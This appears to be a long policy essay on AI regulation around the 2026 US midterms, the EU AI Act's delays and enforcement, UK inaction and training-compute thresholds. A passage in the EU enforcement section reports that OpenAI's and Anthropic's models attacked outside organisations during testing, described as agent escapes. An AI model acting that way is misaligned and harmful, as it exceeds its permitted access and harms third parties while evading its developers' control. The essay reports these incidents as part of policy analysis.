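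Some of the advertising relied on hostility between the parties. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gives two examples. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams, a House candidate in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, an advertisement for the Republican Chris Gober, whom the network also supported, called him a "MAGA warrior". Lobbyists can evidently exploit affective polarisation on both sides to elect people who may agree with them about AI.

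Not all of the candidates proved dependable. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. McAdams, who also won, has called for federal guardrails.

### Alex Bores's defeat

Bores, the legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, ran for a heavily Democratic House seat in Manhattan, so the party's primary in June 2026 effectively decided the winner. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Estimates of Public First's spending in his support range from $13 million to $15 million. With 85 per cent of the votes counted, Micah Lasher, another state legislator, led Bores by 39 per cent to 35 per cent.

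This was a victory for Leading the Future, but it is weak evidence of what voters think of AI rules. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lasher campaigned on AI safety too. He was also supported by a $10 million super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, and endorsed by Governor Hochul, who had insisted on weakening Bores's bill. Many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as an enemy of the industry. Bores told Sledge that the spending had "served to elevate the issue of AI".

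The attack may still have worked as a warning. Legislators in other states now know that sponsoring an AI safety bill can bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising if they later run for Congress. But they have also seen that a rival network may spend even more to defend them.

It also cost Leading the Future further money from two donors. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he backed out after many OpenAI employees objected. The investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not contribute again.

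### Retreat from the general election

Both networks then avoided most contested races. Sledge's analysis of federal records, published five days before the election, found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. Most of its 41 winners would have won anyway, so their number is a poor measure of its influence.

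The main exception was South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Defeats like this one were common. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto or AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races they spent on that were called by the next morning. But Republicans lost nearly everywhere that night, so anyone who had backed them in close races was bound to do badly. The results damage the networks' reputation for winning elections, but they are weaker evidence that AI money repels voters.

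### How much AI mattered to the result

Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for*). In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Voters also approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures to limit data centres.

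Other polls make the issue look minor. In October *The New York Times* and Siena asked people to name, in their own words, the most important issue in deciding their vote. Fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that Gallup's respondents ranked the subject tenth out of eleven, ahead of only climate change, and that 21 of the successful ballot measures were in Ohio. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI does not seem to have decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

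These findings are compatible because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. Evidently, many people considered AI when voting, but almost nobody voted mainly because of it. Neither kind of question measures how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue.

The August survey comes closer to testing that. Among opponents of data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to voting Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey cannot distinguish voters who turned to the Democrats because of data centres from voters who already preferred the party and adopted its position.

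Party loyalty usually seems to have outweighed opposition to data centres. Most Republicans opposed having a new data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze new data centre connections to the grid in August but still lost. Hashim's more modest reading of the election is therefore more convincing, although the issue may have decided a few close contests.

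Opposition to data centres is also a poor guide to opinion on frontier models. When people in the August survey were asked to explain their opposition, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of electricity and water. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Someone who votes against a data centre because of its noise or water use may not have a view on whether outsiders should audit OpenAI.

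### Pressure to act and the risk of a party label

Politicians' beliefs about why an election turned out as it did can matter more than the actual causes. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) reports an October prediction by Evan Swarztrauber, a technology policy consultant, that a narrow Democratic win would let Republicans claim vindication for light regulation, while a wave that flipped the Senate could push them towards tougher bills. The wave came, and Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said afterwards that her party's "beat China" message had failed where it was most needed.

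Electoral pressure has also reached Democrats who once resisted strict rules. Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, published a long report in the autumn of 2026 calling for tough oversight, and said he was willing to call a special session of California's legislature. Walters (2026) notes in *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* that Newsom is very likely to run for president in 2028. His change of position suggests that politicians' deregulatory sentiment can fade quite quickly once it becomes unpopular.

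Pressure doesn't guarantee good rules, though. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that the longer Washington waits, the more likely it is to respond to a crisis with hasty measures that damage American competitiveness without protecting people.

The other danger is that AI regulation becomes a Democratic cause. Walters reports that Democrats spent more than $100 million on advertisements portraying Republicans as too accommodating to AI companies. An analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) found that Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress and governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Republicans who won despite such advertisements have a reason to deny Democrats a legislative victory. Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, sees a risk for Democrats as well. If they pass an AI law and the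 AI boom then collapses, voters may blame the law whatever the real cause.

Voters do not yet clearly favour either party on AI. In the October poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on the issue and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Republicans can therefore still compete for voters who are worried about AI. Levin thinks Senator Josh Hawley or Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida could run against Vice President JD Vance for the 2028 Republican presidential nomination on an anti-AI platform. Such a contest would probably do more than Democratic victories to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue.

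For now, the pressure to act looks stronger than partisanship, because so many Republican voters already want more regulation. But the filibuster still lets a network that struggles to win contested seats block a bill by persuading enough Republican senators to oppose it, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, hinted after the election. Those senators can also respond to public anger by supporting limits on data centres, which is easier for them than voting for audits of frontier developers.

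## The European Union's AI Act and its delays

The European Union has no filibuster, and no party comes close to a majority in its Parliament, so every law needs a coalition. In the Council, where national governments vote, most laws pass with the support of 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the population. In March 2024 the Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Two years later the EU postponed large parts of it. A deadlock between two parties cannot explain the postponement, so the Act is a useful test of the other explanations.

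### From proposal to enforcement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal classified AI by its use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and set demanding rules for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. The Commission's *AI Act* still describes the law mainly in these terms. This approach works well for software with one purpose, but general-purpose models have many uses, and the original proposal had no rules for such models.

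National governments began drafting limited provisions on general-purpose AI in 2022. ChatGPT's release that November made it obvious how little these provisions covered, and in June 2023 the Parliament added duties for the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy then tried to replace these duties with self-regulation. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with the American laboratories. The final deal, in December 2023, kept binding duties but reserved the strictest for the most capable models.

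| Date | Stage | Years since the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the Act | 2.9 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 3.3 |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply | 3.8 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply | 4.3 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 5.3 |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement extends to models already on sale in August 2025 | 6.3 |
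| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) | 6.6 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) | 7.3 |

The staggered enforcement dates for new and older models come from Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

These figures overstate how long the frontier rules took, because the 2021 proposal did not contain those rules. Less than 26 months passed between the Parliament's text of June 2023 and the first binding duties. California took slightly less time to get from SB 1047 to SB 53, but the European duties began five months before SB 53 took effect. However, nobody could punish a company for ignoring the European duties during their first year.

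### What providers of the most capable models must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also notify the Commission's AI Office, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The Commission expects these providers to consider biological, chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control over the model.

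The Act contains little detail on how to do any of this. Independent experts supplied it in a code of practice, published on 10 July 2025 after a process with nearly 1,000 participants. Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers. The third, on safety and security, is only for providers of the most advanced models, and works broadly as follows.

1. The company writes a framework that sets out in advance how much risk it will accept.
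2. Before release, it tests the model, usually with help from outside evaluators, and compares the results with those limits.
3. It goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report explaining why.
4. After release, it keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The company sets its own limits, as under SB 53. The main difference is what officials can do if they find those limits too generous. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million for a company with €20 billion in revenue. California can fine the same company at most $1 million per violation.

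AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that Brussels can also bar a company from the European market. But the Act does not require developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model, so the AI Office will often be dealing with one that people already use.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta declined to sign. No leading Chinese developer is on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must find another way to prove they meet them, while signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing is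 voluntary, but the code is much stronger than the promises American companies have made to the White House because the duties it covers are legally binding.

### The turn towards simplification

The political mood changed soon after the Act entered into force. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report that named heavy regulation of technology as one reason the European economy was falling behind. That November EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". Since February 2025 the Commission has proposed ten packages to simplify existing laws, on subjects from agriculture to chemicals, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The AI package was one of the ten, so it was part of a general campaign to reduce regulatory burdens, which is clear evidence of deregulatory sentiment.

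In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The Commission refused, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August. The Trump administration criticised the code of practice, and JD Vance had already attacked European technology rules in his Paris speech in February.

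The Act also had a practical problem, because by late 2025 key technical standards for its high-risk rules were not ready and some countries had not set up the authorities that would supervise companies. The rules set broad goals, such as accuracy and resistance to attack, which European standards bodies are meant to turn into specific requirements. A company that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the law. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the delays in standards and supervision had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

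On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. It wanted the high-risk rules to begin some months after it confirmed that standards were available, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The Parliament and the Council turned those deadlines into fixed starting dates. Companies now know when the rules begin, but the rules will not start sooner if the standards arrive early. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to apply the rules without them or postpone a second time.

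### What the EU adopted in 2026

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun. The EU took about seven months to agree to postpone part of the Act, compared with over three years to agree the Act itself. The summary of the main changes below comes from the law firm Cooley.

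| Rule | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels from AI generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
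| AI Office's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |

The final text barely changes the rules for frontier AI. It leaves the articles on providers' duties as they were and changes only the Commission's procedure for assessing codes of practice.

Although the package was presented as simplification, it gave more power to the AI Office, which regulates frontier developers. The Office now has sole responsibility for most products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect the company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover if the company obstructs it.

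Other companies got more relief. Legislators softened the duty to train staff in using AI, moved AI in machinery to separate rules and extended small firms' concessions to somewhat larger ones. But they refused the Commission's request to drop the requirement that makers register systems they judge not to be high-risk.

The changes did not satisfy critics of the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mostly gave itself more time. This is a fair description of the changes to the high-risk rules, since most of those rules will still apply, but later.

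The vote was 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen from about 85 per cent of those taking part in 2024 to about 65 per cent. According to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the liberal Renew group and three groups to the right thought the package did too little to simplify the rules, while the Greens and the Left thought there had been no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail".

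European politicians are divided over AI rules, partly along party lines. They still passed the AI Act because enough groups accepted a text that none of them fully liked. The Act also survived the elections of June 2024, which moved the European Parliament to the right, although it has been delayed. In the United States, by contrast, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office.

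### Which cause fits the delays

Unready standards explain the timing best. Legislators gave the longest postponements to rules that depended on missing standards and national authorities. The duties on general-purpose models, which were supported by the code of practice, stayed on schedule. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considered the delay inevitable because companies could not realistically have met the August 2026 deadline. He also doubted the Commission's claim that the result was friendly to innovation, so he was not simply repeating its argument.

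Late standards do not explain everything in the package. They are no reason to soften staff training or extend small firms' concessions to larger ones. The legislators also blamed late guidance, but much of it was the Commission's own responsibility, and a Commission determined to start on time could have put more effort into it. In September 2025 Draghi said the first stages of the Act had gone fairly smoothly, but he wanted to pause the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. That is a presumption against new rules, and finished standards would not have fully resolved his concern.

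Still, deregulatory sentiment alone does not explain which rules were delayed. The providers of the most capable models are mostly American companies with large lobbying budgets and a sympathetic president, and European firms had also asked for relief on general-purpose models. If pressure from industry and Washington had been decisive, the frontier duties should have been among the first to be relaxed. They probably survived partly because they burden few European companies, while the high-risk rules reach banks, employers and manufacturers in every member state. Illinois Republicans may have found a frontier law easy to support for a similar reason.

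The third possibility, that the technology overtook the law, is the weakest explanation for the delays. It explains the Act's early history well, since the Commission's first draft assumed that each AI system had a known purpose. But the EU added rules for general-purpose models before the bill passed, and those rules started on time. The postponed high-risk rules deal with older problems that are still relevant, such as software that ranks job applicants.

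The EU can also change the law quickly when it wants to. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images spread on X through its AI tool, Grok. By May, legislators had agreed to ban AI systems that produce such images, and the ban took effect in December. As with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the victims were easy to identify.

The most convincing account combines the first two causes. Late standards made it hard to keep the original date, and the campaign for simplification encouraged legislators to add concessions that the late standards did not require. If the standards had been ready, the EU would probably still have amended the Act in 2026, but with a much weaker case for a 16-month delay.

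### The first enforcement

The pace of the technology has caused more trouble for enforcement than for the timetable. Within a month of gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal demands for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, on safety, security and outside evaluation, went to developers including some of the most advanced. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

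Some of those 30 companies may offer only older models, for which enforcement starts in 2027. Even so, many providers seem not to have hurried to meet the duty while nobody could enforce it. The AI Office took on 38 more people to do the work, which is more than CAISI's entire full-time staff.

The July accidents were a harder case. OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the start-up Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had attacked three organisations, also during testing. Both disclosures came just before the Commission's enforcement powers began. In October, the Commission asked both companies for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first enforcement test. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open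 formal proceedings in December or January, although officially the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The Act exempts some research, and these models did their damage during the companies' own tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. Bloomberg's sources say that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is reasonable because the Act requires the largest developers to manage the risk of losing control of a model. But the Act's drafters mainly had in mind companies putting products on the market, and an AI agent can now harm people outside the company before its developer puts it on the market.

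If the Commission wins this argument, a law drafted before such agents existed will have proved fairly adaptable. Otherwise, the EU will need another amendment to cover one of the most serious risks on its own list. Either way, an investigation of two American companies could provoke Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against them, and his reaction would test the EU's political will more directly than the Omnibus did.

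### Britain's missing bill

The United Kingdom faced fewer obstacles than the EU but has no comparable law. Labour won a large majority in July 2024 and could have passed a bill without opposition votes. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, it promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Twenty months later it had published neither a bill nor a consultation, according to the Computer Weekly opinion article *The upcoming King's Speech*. Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and the government has still not published a bill.

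The only proposal specifically targeting advanced AI came from outside the government. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence and restrict the resources needed to build it. The nonprofit ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said this one was unlikely to pass without government support. The government rejected an emergency "kill switch".

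Ministers took limited action after the summer's accidents. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to amend a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, including with measures on reporting serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers. Polo added that incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services attacked by an AI system, not to the company that built the system.

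Britain has a strong public testing body, the AI Security Institute, which examines leading American models before their release. But it relies on access that others can withdraw. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing these models, and the institute only recently resumed its work on them. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access by law once a company sells a model in Europe.

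Party conflict explains almost nothing about the British case, because one party had the votes throughout. Deregulatory sentiment may explain more, but the government kept saying it would legislate, then gave other matters priority, and never argued that a frontier law would do more harm than good. Ministers also had reason to avoid annoying Washington while their testers depended on American goodwill. In the 29 months since the King's Speech, the EU's duties on frontier models have become binding and then enforceable, even though the European Parliament has far more parties and the Council has 27 governments.

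## Training-compute thresholds and whether law can keep pace

Critics of early regulation argue that delays like those in Britain and the EU do little harm, because a law written quickly would probably have been a bad one. This argument is easiest to test on a rule that depends directly on the state of the technology, such as a training-compute threshold. The EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and the state frontier laws all use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine which models they cover.

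### The pacing argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Technology changes faster than legislatures can write and amend laws.
2. Rules written early rest on poor information, so they often regulate the wrong thing.
3. Mistaken rules persist, because companies and officials organise their work around them.
4. Legislators should therefore hold back from detailed statutes and rely on more flexible tools.

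In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses nanotechnology to show how slow lawmaking can be. Fifteen years earlier, he had taken part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law would be enough, but the United States still had no law written for nanotechnology when his piece appeared. Enforcing an old law can be just as slow. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology, recalls in an essay for The Bridge (2018) that the US Justice Department spent years trying to break up Microsoft. By the time it settled for much less, rival web browsers had emerged without its help.

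For the second premise, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wrote the Act to deal with home taping, but the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once.

*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) concentrates on how laws become entrenched. Once a statute has shaped business models and created compliance jobs, the people who depend on it defend it. A mistaken rule in a large market can also spread beyond it. California's furniture flammability rule became a national standard in practice, and flame retardants that may be toxic are now in homes across the country. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "regulation invites path dependency", though Ball accepts that some AI risks are real.

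The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the third depends on the legislature. Amendments to the EU's AI Act entered into force less than two years after the Act itself, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect. Legislators were able to change both laws, although Raposo still regards the amended EU Act as overregulation.

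### The claim that regulation raises the risk

Some critics think that rules can make AI more dangerous. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) bases this argument on the incentives of governments. Politicians think about the next election and their own country, so they neglect distant or global harms. They also favour small, well-organised groups, such as copyright holders, and they want new weapons. Tabarrok points out that governments restricted civilian nuclear power while racing each other to build nuclear bombs.

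Tabarrok's other example is the National Environmental Policy Act, one of the American environmental movement's greatest successes. Its exemptions now favour oil and gas over solar and wind farms, so a law meant to protect the environment slows the move to clean energy. Tabarrok expects AI safety campaigners to do no better, especially because many want a similar system of permits.

The LessWrong essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes this kind of failure in four short stories, meant as illustrations rather than forecasts. In one, a regulator delays a new model over a minor fault in face recognition, and a manager orders a worried safety researcher to stop studying the model's more dangerous abilities and work only on getting it approved. In another, the regulator grants computing power to defence contractors but refuses it to a small group doing safety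 research. In the other two, an American ban drives research to less careful countries, and a licence for large training runs eliminates open-source competition and leaves three companies running the economy.

Rules can also give false assurance. Dickinson and Frazier warn that if a government requires audits but doesn't pay for experts to evaluate them, the public gets little more than the appearance of oversight. They compare this with environmental impact statements, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each despite little information about their benefits.

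These objections are strongest against licensing. In all four stories, officials can forbid someone from training or releasing a model. The EU's Act and the three state frontier laws don't require developers to get permission first. Misdirected effort could still be a problem on a smaller scale, since staff writing California's quarterly summaries have less time to test models.

The argument about incentives also needs a comparison with companies. One reader asked Tabarrok why anyone should trust firms that care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that a firm's value reflects its future profits, just as a retiring farmer looks after the soil to sell the farm for a good price. His argument applies to damage to the owner's property but not to harm to strangers, and shareholders cannot lose more than their investment, however many people an accident kills.

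Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned about regulatory capture, still favours some rules. At a minimum, he wants companies to be required to tell the public what their internal systems can do and to justify their claims about how those systems will behave. These rules would leave officials little discretion for companies to influence.

### Why legislators chose compute

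*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the study that followed Newsom's veto of SB 1047, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. Officials compare a measured quantity with a fixed value, and anyone above that value faces more scrutiny. Ideally, legislators would measure how dangerous a model is, but they have to settle for something they can measure reliably.

Training compute is useful as a regulatory threshold because a developer can calculate it before the model exists, from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days, and the American threshold of 10^26 in about 290. A government could therefore require precautions before training begins, whereas tests for dangerous abilities can only be run once there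 is a model to test.

A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A start-up that adapts someone else's model for dentists falls far below the threshold.

Some evidence suggests that training compute is a reasonable proxy for a model's ability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, has used models' benchmark scores to estimate how much compute went into training them. When it tested the method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is modest for a regulator whose two thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

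### How quickly the lines go out of date

Since 2020, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI puts the plausible range at four to six times a year.

If the training compute of frontier models grows fivefold a year, it takes about 17 months to rise from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP (log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years). At fourfold growth it takes 20 months, and at sixfold growth 15. A threshold that only the very largest models cross at first is therefore one that ordinary models cross about a year and a half later.

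The growth in training compute between GPT-4 and Grok-3 closely fits the calculation. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and that training Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26. That is a 22-fold increase in 23 months, or almost exactly fivefold a year.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023, but the Commission could not enforce the duties attached to it until August 2026. The trend in training compute implies that frontier training runs grew roughly 70-fold between the negotiators' final deal in December 2023 and that date. Epoch AI has identified 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that may be above it. The newest models on its list date from about mid-2025, so the true figure must now be higher.

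Only two models on that list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Nobody has a full count for late 2026, partly because developers often keep the figures secret. The best guide is Epoch AI's forecast *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025), which covers only notable models.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
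| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment stalls | About 10 | 61 |
| Current trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms | About 80 | 528 |

Dickinson and Frazier treat this growth as proof that compute thresholds fail, since a law written for a few extreme cases will come to cover ordinary ones. But counting models overstates the burden, because the 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only 12 companies, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Most new models above the threshold will probably come from companies that already have to comply.

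An outdated compute threshold is hardest on companies well behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that the first Mistral Large and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco each took about 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train, which is just above the EU's threshold but tiny by 2026 standards.

Growth in training compute may also slow. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of that growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months by about 2027, and there is little economic reason to make them longer than that. Companies could make up for this by using more chips.

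### What training compute misses

Larger training runs push more models over compute thresholds, but more efficient methods let capable models stay below them. Estimates in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggest that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that first required 10^26 operations would require 10^25 after about two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster rate.

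Distillation makes the problem worse. A developer trains a small model on a large one's output, and the small model keeps much of the large one's ability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that this separates a model's abilities from the training run that originally produced them. A regulator looking only at the small model's own training would see nothing remarkable.

A trained model can also perform better if it uses more computing power while answering, for instance to reason at greater length or to produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that this could let a model trained with 10^24 operations reach a level of performance that would otherwise need 10^26. These figures are only illustrative, but the direction of the effect is not in doubt. Epoch AI does not apply its benchmark method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's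 o1, because the usual link between scores and training compute may not hold for them.

One remedy, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends, is to count the compute a model uses in service as well as in training. But that amount depends on how customers use the model, so no developer knows it before release. Ansari examines 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use and finds that 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already run. None is adequate against a government that runs the model itself and wants to evade the rules. Ansari therefore sees training compute as a useful first filter, provided other checks follow.

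The two weaknesses call for opposite corrections. Officials should raise the compute threshold about fivefold each year if a law is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, but lower it at least threefold each year if the law is meant to cover every model that could help someone build a weapon. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its threshold but never lower it, so the threshold could keep pace only with the most advanced models. Choosing between these aims is a political decision that better data on training runs will not settle.

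### Thresholds that officials can change

The most direct way to keep a training-compute threshold up to date is to let an agency change it without a new law. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a similar mechanism for adjusting its limits on chemicals. A legislature would need only to delegate this power in a single vote and to fund staff who understand the technology.

The EU has met both conditions. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by itself. The Commission also had good advice. The European Commission (2025) reports that its research centre spent nine months coordinating outside experts, who produced six reports, including one on compute thresholds.

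The threshold has nevertheless stayed where it was. In July 2025 France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for companies to rebut the presumption of risk. In February 2026 a review was on the Commission's internal list of priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. In September, Ansari's survey of current rules still gave the threshold as 10^25.

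No parliament was blocking a change to the threshold, so gridlock cannot be the explanation. Companies want to know which rules will apply next year, and frequent changes to the threshold make that harder. The Commission may also have found that its critics agreed a change was needed but disagreed about what it should achieve.

The EU can correct some mistakes one model at a time. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, six months after a model is designated a systemic risk, the company can ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new reasons. This gives companies a remedy when the compute threshold wrongly includes their models. But the wider criteria for systemic risk, which could bring in a dangerous model below the threshold, were among the tasks the Commission put off in its February list.

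### Duties tied to the company

Legislators can also regulate companies by revenue, which appears in audited accounts and which a developer cannot reduce by distilling a model. SB 53 places most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the growing number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations adds few companies to its top tier.

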